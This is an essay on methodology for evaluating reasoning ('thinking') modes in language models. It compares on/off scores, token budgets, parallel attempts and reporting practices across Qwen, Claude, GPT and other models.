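An "Instruct" model used as the non-thinking baseline may also reason at length. In *Path-Lock Expert*, the original Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 23.3% with it off. The Instruct version, which Alibaba released separately, scored 63.3% with answers that averaged 9,932 tokens. Thinking therefore appears to add about 45 points when the baseline is the off mode, but only about 5 when it is the Instruct version. The two versions had different training, so neither figure is a correction of the other. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, describes several recent Instruct models that write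 thousands of tokens of partial attempts and self-questioning on AIME problems.

### Reasoning with thinking off

Even when both settings use identical weights, turning thinking off only makes the model skip its reasoning section, and it can still reason in the answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. The table gives accuracy and average output length.

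| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9%, 703 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens |
| GPQA | 30.2%, 775 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's answers on AIME were more than twice as long as the older model's. They also contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the older model never used. On an AIME problem about a triangle, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning section empty, wrote a solution, added "Wait — this is not correct" and ended with the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it reached the correct answer, 113.

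These words were much rarer with thinking off. The accuracy figures imply that each benchmark was run ten times. On that basis, there was one reflective word for every eight answers on MATH-500 and about 0.6 per answer on AIME, compared with 17 and 41 per answer with thinking on. Wang and colleagues also had another model judge the answers of three Qwen3 models, and it classified 92% to 100% of those with thinking off as containing reasoning. This is less surprising given that the example prompt in the paper asks the model to reason step by step. The older model must also have written out some working, or its AIME answers would have been far shorter than 1,729 tokens.

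The older model also differs from Qwen3-8B in its training, so a better test starts from one base model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in three ways: with long reasoning only, with direct answers only, and with a mixture that taught it both modes. On MATH-500, the mixed model scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, while the model trained only on direct answers scored 53.1%. Thinking therefore added about 9 points when measured against the same model with thinking off, but 33 points when measured against the direct-only model. Even with thinking off, the mixed model's answers averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the direct-only model. On AIME 2024, the two were much closer in length, at 854 and 583 tokens.

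How much a model reasons in its response with thinking disabled also depends on the type of question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, looked for explicit steps of inference in the text before the answer. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at least one such step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. One short calculation counts as a step, so the reasoning was not necessarily long. Across the models they tested, such steps were rarest on yes/no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. A model with thinking disabled can therefore give nearly bare answers on one benchmark and worked solutions on another.

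Stricter prompts bring the baseline closer to a direct answer, but they also lower accuracy. When five models with thinking fully disabled were told to give only the answer, the share of bare answers to open-ended questions rose from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Full compliance would probably lower accuracy further, since most responses still contained other text. The ordinary prompt is therefore better for measuring what a user gains by switching thinking on. To measure what the model can do without writing any working, the strict prompt is better, provided the tester checks that the responses contain only the answer.

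An off mode can also improve by becoming more like the thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, gave Qwen3-8B extra reinforcement learning on mathematics with thinking off. Its score on 90 AIME problems with thinking off rose from 17% to 43%, its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of reflective words rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model scored 74% with thinking on. Measured against that score, the gap between the modes shrank from 57 points to 31.

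Two interventions suggest that the model was mostly recovering an ability it already had. Zhu and colleagues substituted the original model's values for the part of the trained model's activations that distinguishes the two modes, and this removed 75% of the gain. When they instead amplified the weight changes from training, the model began to write the marker that closes a reasoning section, in up to 51% of answers, although it had never opened one.

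Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, ran a similar test on three models and three training methods. In the nine cases where training raised scores with thinking off and moved the activations towards the thinking mode, reversing that movement removed 42% to 79% of the gain. The reversal also made the models repeat themselves more, which could account for some of the loss, but equally large changes in a random direction had almost no effect on accuracy. If a newer model gains less than an older one from turning thinking on, it may therefore be because the newer model reasons more with thinking off, rather than because its thinking mode is less helpful.

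### When the off mode is unusually weak

The baseline can also be too weak. If developers put most of their work into the thinking mode, the model's direct answers may be worse than the same base model could give, and the gain from thinking will look larger than it would against a good ordinary model.

Wang and colleagues developed a training recipe that removed most of the reflective text from answers given with thinking off. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 63.6% on MATH-500 with thinking off, while Alibaba's ordinary Instruct version of the same base model scored 75.4% with answers of similar length. With thinking on, the recipe-trained model scored 86.8%, which is 23 points more than with thinking off but only 11 more than the Instruct version. Phi-4 with thinking off also scored below its ordinary version, at 67.8% against 80.0%. Llama 3.1 8B with thinking off scored about the same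 as its ordinary version, at 49.9% against 49.5%.

The quality of the direct examples is a more likely explanation for this weakness than learning to think, because the model that Wang and colleagues trained only on direct answers did even worse, at 53.1%. Alibaba's ordinary version also had far more training than an academic team could provide.

*Path-Lock Expert* shows how much the off score can depend on a design choice. Its method gives each mode its own copy of part of every layer, so that training one mode interferes less with the other. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised Qwen3-4B's off score on AIME 2024 from 35.3% to 44.7% and halved the length of the answers. The thinking scores were almost equal, at 60.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 61.3% with the paper's method, so switching thinking on added 25 points in the first case and 17 in the second.

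Some evidence suggests that Qwen3-8B also performs below what its weights allow when thinking is off. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that many more attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, are active with thinking off than with it on. Disabling some of them improved the thinking-off scores on several benchmarks, most of all on AIME. Weak direct answers may also explain part of GPT-5.6 Terra's large gain from "none" to "low" on AIME 2026, but outsiders can't retrain the model to find out.

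### Reasoning training or extra tokens?

An on/off test also can't show how much reasoning training contributes, because the model has had that training under both settings. Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the thinking in an analysis written almost a year after o1's release. For each model family, it fitted a curve relating benchmark scores to the computing power used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It then used the curve to estimate how much more of that computing power an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

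Separating the effect of training from the effect of extra tokens relies on Claude models. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off represents the training, and turning thinking on in 3.7 Sonnet represents the extra tokens. The combined gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10, and the two steps contributed roughly equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times for each step.

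This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Anthropic called the model without extended thinking an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, which fits that assumption but also allows for other improvements. Epoch AI's estimate of the effect of reasoning training would include any such improvements. It would also include the effect of some extra tokens, because 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off already produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning thinking on multiplied the output by a further factor of 10 to 20, depending on the budget, and larger budgets tended to give larger gains. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. The even split is a reasonable description of one model on a few benchmarks, but other models could differ greatly.

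A split of this kind may not have a single right answer at all. Take these invented scores:

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 30% | 35% |
| With reasoning training | 40% | 70% |

If we add the training first, it contributes 10 points and the tokens contribute 30. If we add the tokens first, they contribute 5 points and the training contributes 35. The order matters here because a model has to learn how to use a long chain of reasoning before the extra length helps much. Epoch AI's Claude comparison covers only the first order. Testing the other would require Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason at the same length without the training.

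### The same tokens, spent differently

A tester may also ask whether the tokens used for thinking would achieve more in another form. Ma, He and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The model has no setting to turn thinking off, so they filled its reasoning section with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let it write the solution from there.

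Without a token limit, the model scored higher with thinking on most benchmarks when it had one attempt, but it used two to five times as many tokens. The researchers then gave both settings the same token limit. When a response reached the limit, the software ended any unfinished reasoning and made the model give a final answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. With about 3,500 tokens, the model did better with thinking on a single attempt, but better without it when two or more attempts counted.

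The low-budget result partly reflects the interruption. A model that normally thinks for thousands of tokens has barely begun its reasoning after 700, so its final answer is little more than a guess. A model trained to reason briefly, as at a low effort level, might do much better with the same 700 tokens.

The advantage across several attempts also shrinks once the software has to choose one answer. The next table shows the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and the share solved when the software chose by a vote that gave more weight to answers the model was more confident in. Each attempt had 3,500 tokens on AIME and 2,400 on AMC.

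| Benchmark | Any attempt correct: without thinking | With thinking | Chosen answer correct: without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |

The 14-point lead on AIME 2025 falls to 3 points, which is one problem out of 30. Parallel attempts are more useful when a program can check them. On two sets of formal proofs, where a proof checker picked out the correct attempts, short parallel attempts matched one full run with thinking in a seventh of the time and with a quarter of the total tokens. Programming was an exception. On LiveCodeBench, emptying the reasoning section hardly reduced token use, and thinking did better on single attempts even at low budgets.

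*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares two ways of using 16,000 tokens per question. Several separate chains of reasoning gave about 22% higher accuracy than one chain that the researchers kept extending by telling the model to wait and think more. Thinking was on in both conditions, so this is evidence for spreading thinking over several attempts, not for turning it off.

Another control keeps the length of the reasoning but replaces its content. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) applied it to image generators that write a passage of reasoning before they draw. A judge scored the images from 0 to 2. On one generator, BAGEL, the model's own reasoning raised the average score by 0.40, while general photographic advice of the same length lowered it by 0.05. A single descriptive sentence from an unrelated language model raised it by 0.34. The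 gain evidently did not come from the extra length, and the model's own reasoning added little beyond what a short description of the image provided.

The benefit also depended on how much room the prompt's score left for improvement. Xu and colleagues grouped the prompts by their scores on one set of images and measured the effect on a second set, which avoids most of the regression to the mean described in the section on strong baselines. The model's own reasoning added 0.61 to the score on prompts where the generator had failed without reasoning, and had no detectable effect on prompts where the generator had succeeded.

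These results don't carry over directly to written answers. In an image generator, the reasoning only has to specify what a separate drawing stage should depict, whereas a language model can use each step to work out the next. In the closest parallel for text, He and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens of a model's reasoning hurt accuracy as much as erasing them, which also suggests that content matters more than length. An on/off comparison alone could not have shown this in either study, because turning thinking off removes both the length and the content.

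### Between off and fully on

Testing several thinking limits can reveal changes that comparing thinking on with thinking off would miss. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models interpret sentences such as "Some boys play", which usually implies that not all of them do. When Qwen3-8B's thinking was stopped after 128 tokens, it drew this inference 37 percentage points more often than with thinking off. It drew the inference 22 points less often than with thinking off when the limit was 1,024 tokens, and 28 points less often when there was no limit.

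The researchers cut the reasoning off externally, so a 128-token limit here isn't the same as a low effort level. But they ran each condition with three random seeds and calculated intervals from paired items, which makes the reversal much more credible than a dip in a single run.

Some models don't let users turn thinking off. Simon Willison's Weblog lists a "none" setting for the three GPT-5.6 models but not for GPT-6 Astra, whose lowest level is "low". Comparing Astra's settings therefore shows the effect of more thinking, but not how thinking compares with no thinking. The step from no thinking to the lowest level can make the largest difference in score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Terra on AIME. If an open-weight model has no off setting, researchers can force its reasoning section to be empty, as Ma and colleagues did, but the model may never have learned to answer that way.

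A higher level also doesn't always mean more tokens. In Willison's drawing test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 3,511 output tokens at medium and 3,454 at high. With only one drawing per level, the order could easily be chance, but the result is still a good reason to plot scores against measured tokens as well as level names.

### Sampling, limits and missing answers

Changing the thinking setting can force other settings to change. OpenAI lets users adjust GPT-5.4's temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, only when the thinking setting is "none". At any other level, a request that includes a temperature returns an error. A tester who sets the temperature to zero at "none" for more repeatable answers can't do the same at "medium", so comparing the two results would reflect a change in randomness as well as in thinking. Leaving the temperature out of both requests removes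 that particular difference.

Limits on output length lower scores more with thinking on, because those runs are longer. Suppose a model solves 65% of tasks with thinking off and 60% with thinking on, but 13% of the thinking attempts reach the limit before giving an answer and score zero. Without the limit, the thinking score could be anywhere from 60% to 73%, so we can't tell which setting is better. Leaving out the unfinished attempts gives 60/87, or 69%, but that is probably too high, since models tend to run out of tokens on harder tasks.

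With thinking on, Qwen3-4B scores 6 points higher on AIME 2024 in *Path-Lock Expert* than in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, and its answers are about 40% longer. A higher limit on answer length would explain both differences, though other settings may have differed too. Liu and Honavar's results show the effect of a limit more clearly. When they pushed MiniCPM4.1-8B's activations further towards its thinking mode, its accuracy fell by 4 points from its peak as more of its answers reached the limit.

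A token limit may interfere with the setting that turns thinking off. According to the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, the empty answers at "none" described earlier appeared only when the request also set a token limit. A second user reproduced the fault, but not in OpenAI's newer Responses interface, and a reply said that OpenAI's engineers were looking into it. Another user suggested instead that the affected interface withholds any incomplete answer and records its tokens as reasoning. If so, the recorded reasoning tokens aren't evidence that the model was thinking.

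A model may also decline to answer more often at one setting than at another. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more than 58% of factual questions with thinking off, and that GPT-5 declined 75% of the questions on the FRAMES benchmark at "minimal" effort. Declining lowers accuracy but also prevents false answers. If a model guesses more often with thinking on, it can give more correct answers and more false ones, but accuracy counts only the correct ones. The study also treats GPT-5 at "minimal" effort as equivalent to Gemini and Claude with a thinking budget of zero and Qwen3 with thinking switched off, although "minimal" still allows a few reasoning tokens.

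### What a study should report

Most of these problems are easy to spot if a study publishes a few details:

- the exact setting in each request, including defaults, along with the model version, prompt, sampling values, output limit and available tools. Without the effort level, for example, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.4 was thinking in the planning study by La Malfa and colleagues. For agents, the tools matter because some found existing fixes more often at higher effort.
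- thinking tokens and answer tokens, separately for each setting. These show whether the model reasoned in its answers with thinking off, and whether it thought at all with thinking on.
- the number of cut-off, empty and declined answers at each setting, with the rule for scoring them.
- repeated runs at one setting, so that readers can see how many results change by chance.
- the number of gained and lost tasks, and preferably the result for every task.

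*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shows that the counts of gained and lost tasks can be reported briefly. On 77 questions from the American law school admission test, GPT-5 answered 72 correctly with thinking off and 76 with it on. It gained four questions and lost none, which gives a McNemar p-value of 0.125. GPT-5 could have gained at most five questions, because it had missed only five with thinking off, so the weak result reflects the size of the test more than the effect of thinking. On a set of 1,037 questions, thinking added 3.4 points, with a p-value below 0.001.
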